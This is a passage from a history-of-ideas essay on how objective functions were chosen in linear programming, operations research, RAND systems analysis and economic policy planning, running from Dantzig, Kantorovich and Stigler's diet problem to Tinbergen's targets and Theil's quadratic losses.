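An *implied price* is the amount by which the total would rise if the baker had one more unit of the resource. Under the first objective, an eleventh oven hour would let her make 5 cakes and 6 loaves and earn £27. A seventeenth kilogram of flour would let her make 7 cakes and 3 loaves, which also earn £27. Under the council's objective, more flour is worth nothing, because ten loaves leave 6 kilograms unused. The oven, the flour and the recipes are the same in every row, so whether more flour is worth buying depends on whose objective she uses.

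The bakery also illustrates Dantzig's complaint about ground rules. "Waste nothing" gives the most profitable plan at the old prices, shown in the first row. Once the profit on bread falls, a baker who still follows the rule earns £22, when she could earn £24 by leaving the oven empty for two hours.

The values in the objective don't have to be exact. The plan of 6 cakes and 4 loaves is best as long as a cake is worth between one and two loaves. Outside that range another corner is the best plan, though near the boundary the two plans are worth almost the same.

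### What the Air Force could compute

Dantzig was chief mathematician on SCOOP, an Air Force planning project. His *Programming of Interdependent Activities* (1949) presented the linear function that a planner would maximise to find the "optimum" program. For years, the Air Force's own problems were too large to solve this way. In 1951 an early computer took 18 hours to solve a deployment model with 48 equations and 71 variables, according to INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007).

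Alex Orden, another member, recalled that SCOOP's main planning work used "triangular" models, in which each quantity follows from the ones before it. A planner who knows how many missions to fly can calculate the fuel, then the tankers to carry it, then the drivers. These calculations were simple enough for a model of about 25,000 activities in 36 periods, but they left nothing to maximise.

Klein points out in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that the procedure mimicked the chain of command. It started with a war plan based on guidance from the top of the Department of Defense and then worked out what the plan required. The Air Force's largest models therefore had an exogenous objective but no objective function. Somebody senior chose a target as the objective, and the calculation didn't compare it with other targets.

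Oil companies were the first big commercial users of the full method. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who later developed goal programming, worked with an engineer from a Gulf Oil refinery on blending aviation fuel. Klein says the industry led partly because it needed only modest computing power. It probably also helped that a refinery could state its objective in dollars.

### Kantorovich and the state plan

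The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on the same kind of problem eight years before Dantzig. The Plywood Trust had asked his institute in Leningrad how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. In his 1939 report, translated into English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), he argued that such problems arose mostly in the Soviet economy. He wrote that a capitalist makes whatever brings the most profit, whereas a Soviet enterprise has to fulfil the state plan. The plan fixed both the total output and the proportions of different products, and an enterprise that exceeded its total still had to keep to those proportions.

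He illustrated the method with a factory that makes an item from two parts. Its machines can make these numbers of either part in a day:

| Machines | First part, each | Second part, each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milling machines | 10 | 20 |
| 3 turret lathes | 20 | 30 |
| 1 automatic lathe | 30 | 80 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the factory produces 77 complete items a day. Kantorovich improved on this by comparing the trade-off between the parts on each machine. Making one more of the first part means making two fewer of the second on a milling machine, one and a half fewer on a turret lathe, and almost three fewer on the automatic lathe. The turret lathes should therefore make only the first part and the automatic lathe only the second, while the milling machines make both, in whatever proportion keeps the factory's totals equal. The factory then produces 86 items,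 11% more, with the same machines. In the Plywood Trust's real problem, the gain was 5%.

For larger problems he gave each part a number, which he called a *resolving multiplier*. Each machine should make the part for which its output times the part's multiplier is highest. In this example the multipliers are 2 and 1. A turret lathe scores 40 on the first part and 30 on the second, the automatic lathe scores 60 and 80, and a milling machine scores 20 on both, so it can make either.

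These multipliers are implied prices, and they too depend on the objective. If the plan required four of the second part for every one of the first, the turret lathes would have to make both parts and the first multiplier would fall to 1.5.

When the proportions of the products are fixed, no one has to decide how much one product is worth in terms of another. *On an Industrial Programming Problem of Kantorovich* describes the objective as making an ordered package of products as large as possible. A surplus of one part adds nothing to the package, however useful it might be elsewhere. Kantorovich also considered a factory with no assigned mix, which would maximise az + by. Here z and y are the numbers of two items and a and b are their values in roubles, so someone would have to set those values.

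Kantorovich estimated that solving one of his production-planning problems by hand took five or six hours at most. This is evidence against Dantzig's view that nobody could act on an explicit objective before 1947, at least for a problem the size of a plywood factory. Dantzig wrote that the Soviet Union neglected Kantorovich's work for ideological reasons, and Western economists learned of it only around 1959.

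### Efficient plans without weights

In June 1947 Dantzig visited Tjalling Koopmans, an economist in Chicago, hoping that economists already knew how to solve his problem. They didn't, but Koopmans had worked on wartime shipping and saw at once what the model could do for economics. In *Efficient Allocation of Resources* (1951), Koopmans used the model to show how much an analyst can find out before anyone has valued the products.

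He called a plan *efficient* if no other possible plan gives more of one final product without giving less of another. Of the bakery's 60 plans, 9 are efficient. Seven fill the oven, from 10 loaves and no cakes to 4 loaves and 6 cakes. The other two make 2 loaves and 7 cakes, or no loaves and 8 cakes. The baker can reject the remaining 51 without knowing whether she works for a profit or for the council. Zadeh later proposed much the same idea for control engineers.

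Koopmans proved that every efficient plan has a set of prices at which no activity makes a profit and every activity in use breaks even. The prices come from the technology and the requirement of efficiency and don't presuppose a market. As long as the oven is full and there is flour to spare, the baker gives up one loaf to bake another cake. Once the flour has run out, the baker gives up two. At 6 cakes and 4 loaves, baking one more cake means two fewer loaves, but baking one fewer cake allows only one more loaf, so any price for a cake from one to two loaves fits that plan.

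Choosing among the efficient plans requires what Koopmans called "steering prices" on the final products. He allowed either a central authority or a market to set them, and a market's prices would reflect consumers' preferences weighted by their incomes. Managers could then expand the activities that make a profit and contract those that make a loss. He claimed only that these rules would keep an already efficient economy efficient.

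This separates the analyst's work from the client's more cleanly than Dantzig's single function does, but it leaves the client with most of the difficult decisions. A plan that makes 8 cakes and no bread is efficient even during a famine, and the more products there are, the less often one plan beats another on all of them.

Koopmans also noticed that the Air Force had revived central calculation, which economists had given up. Robbins and Friedrich Hayek had argued that no central office could calculate an efficient plan for an economy, and their socialist opponents had replied by proposing prices instead. The Air Force had no market to supply prices, so it returned to central calculation and hoped that computers would make it feasible.

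He described its objective as getting the most "military effectiveness or security" from given resources, or equivalently as reaching a required level of security at the lowest cost. The second version puts only money in the objective function, but somebody still has to decide how much security is enough and how to measure it. Analysts at the RAND Corporation would soon face this problem.

### The cheapest adequate diet

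The diet problem has the same form, with nutrition in place of security. In 1945 George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet, chosen from 77 foods, that would give a man enough of nine nutrients for a year. By trial and error he found one that cost $39.93 at 1939 prices. Dantzig's colleagues later used the problem as a large test of the new simplex method. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent 120 man-days on it, according to NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, and found that the lowest possible cost was $39.69.

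The exact solution saved 24 cents a year, far less than the cost of what the objective left out. Stigler observed that professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his, a difference of roughly $40 to $80 a year, because dieticians considered taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He knew the objective was incomplete and didn't treat the answer as advice. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

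Farmers do use such diets for their animals. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) describes the diet problem as ineffective for producing diets that people would follow literally, but of great value for mixing chicken and cattle feed. The objective leaves out less of what a farmer cares about, because he cares about the cost of the feed and the growth of his hens, and much less about whether they tire of the food.

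In 1990, Dantzig told the story of how he had later tried to plan his own meals by computer. *Optimized Diet*, a section of a linear programming textbook, retells it with some doubt about whether it is true. The first solution included several litres of vinegar a day. After Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next solution was a diet based on about 200 bouillon cubes. The textbook's own example is a cheap vegetable side dish. The solution is 290 grams of pickled cucumber with a little cabbage and carrot, and *Optimized Diet* suggests adding a limit on cucumber.

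Such menus result partly from the mathematics. When a linear program has a best plan, the simplex method finds one that uses no more activities than there are constraints, so a diet with nine nutritional requirements needs at most nine foods. Kantorovich had welcomed the same property in factories, because it meant most machines could work on one part all day.

A linear objective also gives the two-hundredth bouillon cube the same value as the first. When Dantzig first presented his method to economists, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "we all know the world is nonlinear". John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method where its axioms hold, and only there. A person's enjoyment of food clearly doesn't satisfy those axioms.

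The usual remedy for an unpalatable diet is still to look at the menu and add a constraint. In AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models*, a tutorial for modelling software, the cheapest diet is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, at $88.20. The tutorial then requires exactly the specified amount of each vitamin instead of at least that amount. This adds chicken and meat loaf to the diet and raises the cost to $89.99. Nobody wants an exact quantity of vitamin C for its own sake, but the new constraint happens to produce a more varied menu.

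By Dantzig's definition, a limit on pickled cucumber or a ban on vinegar is a ground rule. It is a means to a dinner that someone would want to eat, and it substitutes for stating that objective. Dantzig had removed such rules from military planning because they hid the goal. He had to bring them back when planning his own meals because the goal he had stated was incomplete, and he could find out what was missing only by looking at the results.

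Like the shopper looking for a drill, Dantzig may have had a complete ranking all along, but the computer could use only what he had written down. Each run also showed him only the one omission that had shaped the cheapest or highest-scoring menu, so banning vinegar did not prevent a menu full of bouillon cubes.

*Optimized Diet* remarks that few people can say exactly what they want from their own diet, and that specifying someone else's seems much easier. The person who writes the objective for someone else doesn't have to eat the resulting diet, which may help explain why an objective from outside can look more complete than one's own.

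Correcting an objective in this way works well when people can easily spot a bad result and reject it without harm. Anyone can see that 200 bouillon cubes are a mistake before eating them. In a deployment plan with thousands of activities, an equally bad allocation might be hard to spot until the supplies arrived.

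## Choosing the criterion in operations research

Dantzig's method required a value for every activity in a plan. *Operations research* grew out of the work of scientists who advised military commanders during the Second World War. They usually did simpler calculations, but they first had to decide what to count. An analyst ranks the options by a *criterion*, which stands in for what the client wants but may never have stated.

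### Counting ships instead of aircraft

Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, both worked in the US Navy's operations research group. In *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), they described the subject as a scientific way to give executives "a quantitative basis for decisions". The executive would also consider politics, morale and tradition before making the decision. Analysts ranked the options by numbers called *measures of effectiveness*, and choosing the right measure often solved much of the problem.

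Morse and Kimball's best-known case concerns British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, which were being badly damaged by enemy aircraft. The British put anti-aircraft guns on some of the ships, but the guns were expensive and needed elsewhere. The gunners had little training, and they shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth installing. Then the analysts realised that the guns were there to protect the ships, so the right measure was how often ships escaped. They compared ships that fired with ships that had no gun or didn't use it, and found that gunfire made the bombing considerably less accurate. Morse and Kimball reckoned that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by a factor of more than 2. The comparison settled the argument in favour of the guns.

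Counting ships saved was clearly a better measure than counting bombers shot down, since the guns were there to protect the ships. The comparison between ships that fired and ships that didn't is less secure. Some of the ships that didn't fire may have been slow to see the attack coming, and a bomber would probably hit such a ship more often whether or not it had a gun. The number of ships saved in the Mediterranean also doesn't show what the same guns could have done elsewhere.

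The recommended size of convoys also depended on how losses were measured. An attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so a large convoy lost a smaller share of its ships. If an attack sinks three ships, for example, a convoy of 20 loses 15% of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses 5%. Large convoys seemed no better when judged by the number of ships sunk per attack, but once the analysts measured losses as a share of all the ships crossing the ocean, they recommended larger convoys, and trials confirmed the prediction.

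A good measure also let analysts compare operations that had little in common. For the second half of 1942, Morse and Kimball estimated how many ships the British saved by using aircraft against U-boats in different ways:

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only the convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys | about 3 |
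| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The analysts obtained the last figure by converting lost U-boat patrol time into ships saved. About 1,100 flights against the bases delayed repairs and reduced U-boat patrols by some 15 months in total. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved 15 × 0.8 = 12 ships, or roughly one for every 100 flights.

This worked because all four uses of aircraft served the same purpose. Comparing attacks on ships with attacks on cities was harder. Morse and Kimball distrusted the money value of the damage as a measure, because a building's price may have little to do with its value to a nation at war. They suggested counting the months of labour the enemy would need to replace its losses. That is probably a better measure, but it treats a factory and a ship as equal losses if they take equal work to rebuild, even when the enemy urgently needs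 ships.

### The criterion problem at RAND

After the war, the Air Force paid for much of this work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Charles Hitch, who led its economists, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that when choosing what to measure, analysts usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind" or, if several came to mind, tried them all and compromised. He thought that calculating with the wrong criterion amounted to answering the wrong question.

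Wartime analysts had faced a milder form of this problem. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, gave the example of choosing a formation for bombers attacking Germany. The type and number of aircraft, the bombs and the targets were already fixed, so the analyst could look for the formation that lost the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction. RAND's *systems analysis* extended these methods to decisions about which forces to build over the next ten or fifteen years, when none of those things would be fixed. The best air force for a thermonuclear war is not the best one for small wars, and a force that concentrates on missiles may be right for 1966 but too weak in 1960. The objective of winning or deterring wars is too general to settle such choices, and Hitch wrote that no usable statement of national or Air Force objectives existed, even for the present.

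His colleague Roland McKean distinguished the function the client wants to maximise, such as a firm's profit or a nation's welfare, from the measurable substitute the analyst uses to compare options. People call both the objective. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) illustrates the difference with a machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts to its customers. The firm wants profit, but its researchers probably can't trace the effect of each delivery method on future sales, so they may settle for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours.

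Profit alone cannot rank policies when one earns more this year, another earns more in five years, and a third earns more on average but could ruin the firm. Ranking them requires knowing how the managers weigh the present against the future and how much risk they will accept. McKean thought nobody knew this preference function for a firm, any more than for a person or a government. He told his audience that "nobody is going to hand appropriate criteria to [the researcher] on a platter." The client could help by describing general aims, but the researcher had to choose the criterion.

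If McKean was right, an analyst's objective is only partly exogenous. The client provides a purpose, but the designer chooses the number that represents it, and the solver then optimizes that number.

In 1950 a RAND team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson finished a large study of strategic bombers, which ranked fleets by how much damage they could do to Soviet targets for a given cost. The ranking favoured large numbers of cheap turboprop aircraft. Air Force officers preferred fast jets and objected that the study put no value on the lives of the crews.

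Suppose a budget would buy either slow bombers that destroy 60 targets and lose 100 crews, or jets that destroy 50 targets and lose 20 crews. An analyst who ranks the fleets by targets destroyed per dollar will recommend the slow bombers. In effect he has decided, perhaps without noticing, that ten more targets are worth 80 crews. The officers may also have disliked the result because they wanted to fly jets, but the analysis did leave out crew losses. Including them in the cost would have required putting a price on a crew, and Hitch listed lost crews and budget dollars among the things that analysts often can't add together.

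### When a department optimises its own measure

No chief executive can make every decision, so large organisations divide the work among departments. McKean used the term *sub-optimisation* for a choice that someone below the top makes among a narrow range of options. A department that chooses this way may do very well by its own measure while making the whole organisation worse off.

Suppose the machinery firm tells its delivery department to find the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. Rail would cost $100,000 a year and a fleet of trucks would cost $115,000, so the department chooses rail. But with its own trucks, the firm could also move production to a cheaper site and save $30,000, which would reduce the net cost of the trucks to $85,000. Choosing rail therefore costs the firm $15,000 more than trucks would.

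McKean was especially wary of ratios. Suppose a sales department can spend $10,000 to sell $200,000 of goods, or $30,000 to sell $450,000. If it must maximise sales per dollar of selling expense, it will choose the smaller campaign, which brings in $20 per dollar spent instead of $15. But if the firm makes 20 cents on each dollar of sales before selling expenses, the smaller campaign earns $30,000 and the larger one $60,000.

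Hitch reported a real case from air defence. Each interceptor aircraft carried enough weapons for an even chance of destroying a bomber it intercepted, which looked excellent to officers who remembered the Second World War. But buying and operating an interceptor, and getting it into a position to fire, cost so much that even lavish spending on weapons hardly changed the total. More weapons would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half, while their weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5%. Saving money on weapons therefore made no sense given the cost of the whole defence.

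Measuring each weapon by its cost per kill can mislead for a similar reason. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness* argues that the measure suits weapons that don't affect one another, but often fails when they do. For example, a missile battery near a city may shoot down bombers cheaply only because fighters have already broken up the attack. A planner who compared the two by cost per kill might cut the fighters and so make the missiles less effective.

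McKean advised a department to use the criterion that senior executives would choose if they had time to examine its problem. This is sensible, but it assumes the executives would know what to choose. He also discussed charging departments for what they use. Soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance have a reason to look after them, which is what the Defense Department wants. But if they had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might economise on those too.

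### Objectives that change during the study

Another RAND analyst, Albert Wohlstetter, found that the Air Force's objectives rarely stayed the same. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) recalled the history of the B-36, a very long-range bomber. The Air Force conceived it in 1941 as a way to bomb Germany from America if Britain fell. By 1943 Britain was safe, and the B-36 became insurance against failure to capture islands within reach of Japan. After the war it was insurance against a shortage of overseas bases. Atomic bombs then made it a far more serious weapon, because a few aircraft could now do enormous damage at very long range.

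Wohlstetter also pointed out that "one man's means is another man's objective." For example, a team designing an aircraft's radar may have to make it scan 70 degrees to each side. That requirement serves the system that aims the weapons, which serves the interceptor, which serves the defence of a region. The radar team has to treat its requirement as given or it will never finish the radar. But someone has to check whether the requirement still serves the larger purpose, especially when technology changes quickly.

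Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, concluded that there is no essential difference between means and ends. He wanted analysts to help clarify objectives and to give up "false hopes for authoritarian or external solutions". In his view, nobody could choose sensible objectives without knowing whether they were feasible and what they would cost, and the analysis had to supply much of that knowledge. For example, a town council might ask for a fire engine to reach every house within four minutes, then accept six when the analyst finds that the faster service would need ten new stations.

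Edward Quade, another RAND veteran, made this standard advice in a handbook for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). In *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, Quade (1981) reported that clients seldom have carefully stated objectives, and advised analysts to be glad of it, because a client who states objectives firmly at the start has probably not thought them through. The analyst must then either work towards a defective objective or try to change it at the end.

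Quade gives the example of an official who asks where to put a new medical centre. If the official's real aim is better health in the district, several neighbourhood clinics might do more good, but an analyst who looks only for a site will not discover this. Questioning the objective could also let an analyst substitute his own aims for the client's. To guard against this, Quade would have the analyst show the client what each version of the objective would lead to and ask whether he accepted the consequences.

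He also borrowed an example from Wohlstetter to show how much the choice of measure can matter. A town should hide its police cars if it wants to punish as many speeding drivers as possible, but keep them visible if it wants fewer accidents.

These men were insiders, and most of them had rejected the idea of a ready-made objective by 1960. Yet textbooks that never discuss where objective functions come from suggest that students of optimisation went on learning to start from one. Wohlstetter offered a likely reason. Analysts spend most of their time manipulating models, and those techniques are the easiest part of the work to explain and pass on, "cook-book fashion". A student's choice of what to maximise is much harder to mark than a solution to a linear program. *Measures of Effectiveness and the TALLY* (1973), a RAND paper on air and ground combat models, conceded that the choice still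 depended on judgment and taste. In *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, an analyst who collected his own mistakes admitted that he had more often spent too little effort choosing measures than too much.

### Planning without an agreed objective

The RAND economists still expected an analysis to end with some criterion. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, doubted that governments needed one. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and then look for the best policy. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and discover what they value by choosing between them.

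Lindblom noted that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals supported larger public pensions to strengthen the welfare state, and conservatives supported them to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. An analyst who insisted on settling the objective first might have prevented an agreement that both sides wanted. Lindblom also thought that an official who neglected some value would usually hear from an agency or interest group that cared about it.

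This is a good description of much democratic government, but it depends on organised groups to defend the neglected values and on a tolerable starting point. Small changes may also never lead to a much better policy that is very different from the present one. Morse and Kimball had recognised this limit in their own statistics, which could show whether a slight change in tactics helped but often couldn't predict the effect of completely different tactics.

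Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, thought some problems had no final statement. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), they called these "wicked problems" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or winning at chess. In one of their examples, a planner who says that poverty means low income has to ask what causes low income, and the answer may be the economy, poor schooling or ill health. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so by the time he has fully described the problem he has also chosen a kind of solution. He has no test for when he has finished, and he can't build a motorway as a trial and then remove it without consequences.

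Wickedness seems to be a matter of degree, and Rittel and Webber's list of ten properties combines several difficulties that can occur separately. For example, a dam is hard to undo even if everyone agrees on its purpose, and people can disagree bitterly about a bus timetable that is easy to change. An analyst can still solve part of a wicked problem. C. West Churchman, a Berkeley philosopher who had helped to write an early operations research textbook, accepted this when he introduced Rittel's term to management scientists in 1967. But he thought it morally wrong to tame one part of a wicked problem and let the client believe that the whole problem was solved.

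Russell Ackoff, Churchman's co-author on the textbook, eventually turned against much of the field. In "The Future of Operational Research is Past" (1979), he argued that managers face "messes", sets of changing problems that affect one another. An analyst who solves one problem optimally in isolation may make the others worse. This argument extends McKean's worry about departments to the whole subject. Ackoff added that an optimal solution is optimal only for the model and tends to lose its advantage as conditions change. He wanted the people who would live with a plan to help design the future it was meant to create.

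Peter Checkland of Lancaster University developed a method for clients who disagree about what their organisation is for. An analyst might model a prison first as a means of punishing people, then of reforming them, and then of keeping them away from the public. The staff and officials compare each model with what actually happens and look for changes they can all accept, even if they never agree on the prison's purpose. This avoids imposing one objective, but the result depends heavily on who takes part. Prisoners, for example, may have a model that differs from all three and no chance to present it.

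The field's choice of clients could also limit which objectives it considered. *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (2026) argues that operations research has consistently answered questions from armies and corporations. Its example is the standard delivery-routing problem, which analysts set up to save fuel and money rather than to share the work fairly among drivers. Somebody has to ask for fairness to be included, and drivers rarely commission the study. If they did, an analyst could write fairness into the objective function, for instance by minimising the longest shift, and use the same kind of solver to look for fairer routes.

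### A different objective function

Wolf Häfele, who led IIASA's energy research, kept the objective function but proposed changing what it measured. He and Alan Manne had studied the move from fossil fuels to nuclear power by minimising the total cost of energy over 75 years, with future costs discounted at 10%. At that rate, a cost 75 years away counts for less than a thousandth of the same cost today, so even an objective stated entirely in money reflects a judgement that costs to later generations matter very little.

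Häfele (1975), in *Objective Functions*, suggested maximising *resilience*, an idea he took from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who had found that lakes and other natural systems could absorb several disturbances and then collapse after one more. Häfele imagined a society described by its population and its energy use per person. As people grow richer they demand more safety, which costs more. On one side of a boundary the society can afford this and its population grows. On the other side, the cost of safety eventually overwhelms the economy and the population dies out. If a is the society's distance from the boundary at each moment, its resilience over a period is

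R = 1 / ∫ (1/a) dt

The score rises if the society stays further from the boundary or passes more quickly through the region near it. The planner doesn't have to list every accident that could push the society across, which is an advantage when the worst accident may be one nobody has thought of.

Häfele acknowledged that the mathematics couldn't establish that growth is better than collapse, or determine how to measure the distance. The first judgement is easy, but the second requires a scale that relates a change in population to a change in energy use, which he wrote must be "defined separately". The formula also implies a trade-off between distance and time. A society that spends ten years at a distance of 2 scores 0.2, while one that spends two years at a distance of 1 scores 0.5, so a planner who maximises R will sometimes prefer a brief passage close to disaster to a long one further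 away. Whether that is wise depends on how quickly the danger grows near the boundary, so using the formula means making an assumption about that rate.

### The case for writing the criterion down

Wohlstetter thought people complained more often about the assumptions in systems analyses than about those in ordinary military decisions because the analyses stated theirs. He admitted that many of the complaints were justified, but said that commanders and their staffs made arbitrary assumptions too. Because RAND's bomber study stated its criterion, Air Force officers were able to notice that it had ignored crews. If a general had preferred the same bombers on instinct, his critics would have found it harder to learn whether he had considered the crews.

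Hitch made a similar defence, arguing that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Congress had the same trouble with criteria as analysts, and that a clever speaker could hide a conflict between objectives instead of resolving it. When decision-makers wanted different things, he thought the analyst should say so and tell them which forces would suit each aim. The analyst would then not give a single best answer, but the choice would stay with the people responsible for it.

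The defence is convincing up to a point, but writing down a criterion doesn't ensure that anyone can understand or challenge it. Quade quotes Harry Hatry, an expert on measuring public services, who objected to combining several measures into one score, because the weights contain value judgements that politicians should make but seldom see. Many of the people affected don't see the analysis either. Morse and Kimball reported that analysts had to work out most of the examples in their book in secret, in industry as well as in war, and often had to keep them secret for some time after the executive had acted.

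## Writing down a government's objective

From the 1940s, several economists tried to get politicians to supply the value judgements that Hatry found hidden in analysts' weights. They wanted a numerical version of the social welfare function, which Bergson and Samuelson had left for others to specify. A government could then combine it with a model of its economy to compute the best policy.

### Targets and instruments

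Jan Tinbergen, who became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945, started from a list of targets. He treated the aims of a policy as given and the means as unknown (Tinbergen, 1959). A forecaster does the reverse, assuming a policy and working out its effect on the economy.

Suppose each extra £1 billion of public spending raises national output by £2 billion and worsens the trade balance by £1 billion, because people spend some of the new income on imports. Each 1% devaluation of the currency raises output by £1 billion and improves the trade balance by £1 billion. The government wants £3 billion more output and no change in the trade balance. If g is the extra spending in billions and d the devaluation in per cent, it has to solve

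2g + d = 3
−g + d = 0

The government can meet both targets with £1 billion of spending and a 1% devaluation. If it refuses to devalue, it can reach the output target with £1.5 billion of spending, but the trade balance then worsens by £1.5 billion, and no amount of spending meets both targets. If it is willing to cut taxes as well as spend and devalue, there are three unknowns and only two equations, and many combinations of the three meet both targets.

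Tinbergen's rule is therefore that a government needs as many instruments as it has targets. He called a policy with too few instruments inconsistent and one with too many indeterminate. If the policy is indeterminate, the government has to specify its target more exactly. The instruments also have to affect the targets in different proportions. A devaluation that moved output and trade in the same proportions as spending does would not give the government a second independent instrument.

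A target of this kind is a set point for an economy, and like a thermostat's set point it provides no ranking of the possible misses. A government that can't meet both targets can tell from Tinbergen's equations that it must give something up, but it can't use them to decide what to give up.

Henri Theil, an econometrician in Rotterdam, replaced the fixed targets with a weighted sum of squared misses. For the government that refuses to devalue, the sum to minimise is

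(2g − 3)² + w·g²

where w is the weight on a miss in trade relative to a miss in output. If w is 1, the best policy is £1.2 billion of spending, which raises output by £2.4 billion and worsens the trade balance by £1.2 billion. If w is 4, the government should spend only £0.75 billion, and the two figures become £1.5 billion and £0.75 billion. It no longer needs one instrument for each target, but somebody has to choose w.

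Theil applied the idea to long-range planning in a paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, published in 1965. His planner penalises year-to-year changes in the share of income that a country saves, and any gap between actual and desired growth. Theil's approach did 10% better than a naive one, and a participant at the meeting asked where the 10% came from. The single score did not show whether it came from faster growth in consumption, which was what people ultimately wanted, or from fewer changes of policy.

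### Why Theil squared the misses

Squares have a property that made them very attractive to anyone planning under uncertainty. Let y be the unemployment rate, u the government's instrument and e everything else that affects unemployment, so that

y = a·u + e

The government wants unemployment to equal y*. It doesn't know e, but forecasters can tell it the average value to expect, ē, and the variance, σ². The expected loss is then

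E(y − y*)² = (a·u + ē − y*)² + σ²

The instrument appears only in the first term, which is zero when

u = (y* − ē)/a

This is also what the government would do if it knew for certain that e would equal ē. The variance of e makes the expected loss larger, but no choice of u can reduce that variance. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Theil in 1957 proved much more general versions, for many variables and periods, and the result became known as *certainty equivalence*. Kalman's linear-quadratic regulator has the same property.

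Suppose the unemployment target is 5%, forecasters expect 7%, and each £1 billion of spending lowers unemployment by half a point. The government should spend £4 billion. It should spend the same if the forecasters say 6% and 8% are equally likely, or give any other spread with an average of 7%.

According to Duarte's *A Feasible and Objective Concept of Optimal Monetary Policy* (2009), monetary economists usually say they adopted quadratic losses for this reason. In their account, Simon and Theil had made complicated models solvable on the computers of the time, and William Poole (1970) and then Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace (1975) were among the first to use the tool in monetary economics.

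The theorem holds only when the uncertainty is in e. William Brainard showed in 1967 that the spread matters again if the government is also unsure how well its instrument works. If £1 billion lowers unemployment by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, the best spending falls from £4 billion to £3.2 billion, because every extra pound also adds to the uncertainty about unemployment.

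A bigger drawback of using squares is that they treat misses on either side of the target as equally bad. With a target of 5%, unemployment of 3% scores as badly as unemployment of 7%, and few ministers would agree with that. Suppose a minister objects only to unemployment above 5% and doesn't mind the expense of reducing it. With a certain forecast of 7% she would also spend £4 billion, but if 6% and 8% were equally likely she would spend £6 billion, to be safe in the worse case. Her best policy depends on the spread of the forecast, so certainty equivalence fails for her.

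### Quadratic costs in a paint factory

Simon's theorem came out of a contract that the US Navy gave the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh in 1952 to study the planning of industrial production. The researchers interviewed managers at 15 companies and chose a paint factory that regularly made about 1,500 products, most with seasonal sales. Each month its managers had to decide how much to make and how many people to employ. Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani, John Muth and Simon published the method for making these decisions in *Planning Production, Inventories and Work Force* (1960).

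In the paint factory study, Simon and his colleagues approximated costs with quadratic functions. Too much stock costs money to store, and too little leads to late deliveries and extra changes of machinery, so the cost curve is roughly U-shaped, which matched what managers expected. The team also wanted a problem they could solve exactly, and they wrote that they had deliberately put the simplifications into the criterion for that reason. Klein recounts that Simon had chosen cost functions in a similar way in an earlier study of a truck factory. He wanted to use a calculating technique from the theory of servomechanisms, asked which cost functions would allow it, and found that they had to be quadratic.

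In return they got a rule that a manager could use. Certainty equivalence meant that he needed only one forecast figure for each month's sales, which he could update with

new forecast = old forecast + w·(actual sales − old forecast)

If he expected to sell 1,000 gallons but sold 1,200, and w is 0.25, his next forecast is 1,050. Setting up the decision rule took three hours with a desk calculator, and applying it took five minutes a month.

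The team compared the rule with six years of the managers' past decisions, rather than testing it in the factory, and concluded that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. This saving is easier to believe because a rough objective was good enough here. If the team had put the costs at double or half their true values, the rule would have cost only 11% more than one based on correct figures.

The cost curve was good enough partly because a manager who doubted it could check it against what the factory had spent on storage and overtime. A government has no comparable record of how much harm a percentage point of unemployment does.

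*On the Specification of Unemployment and Inflation in the Objective Function* (Palash, 1977) uses a large model of the US economy to show how much harder the second case is. Many people thought low unemployment was bad only because it led to inflation. If so, a function that penalises both low unemployment and inflation counts the same harm twice. A common fix was to *truncate* the function, so that it neither rewarded nor penalised further falls in unemployment below some level. But if inflation already has its own penalty, there seems to be no reason to stop rewarding lower unemployment at that level.

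Squaring also changes the relative weights as conditions change. If the loss is the square of inflation, a rise from 3% to 4% adds 7 to it and a rise from 11% to 12% adds 23. When outside shocks drove up prices in 1973–74, a quadratic function would therefore have produced a policy that Palash considered far too deflationary. He could correct this by lowering the weight on inflation for those years, but the weights then depended on the state of the economy and on the model as well as on preferences. A linear function avoided this problem, but it was the most likely to give unacceptable plans when the model ran only two or three years ahead and so missed a policy's later effects.

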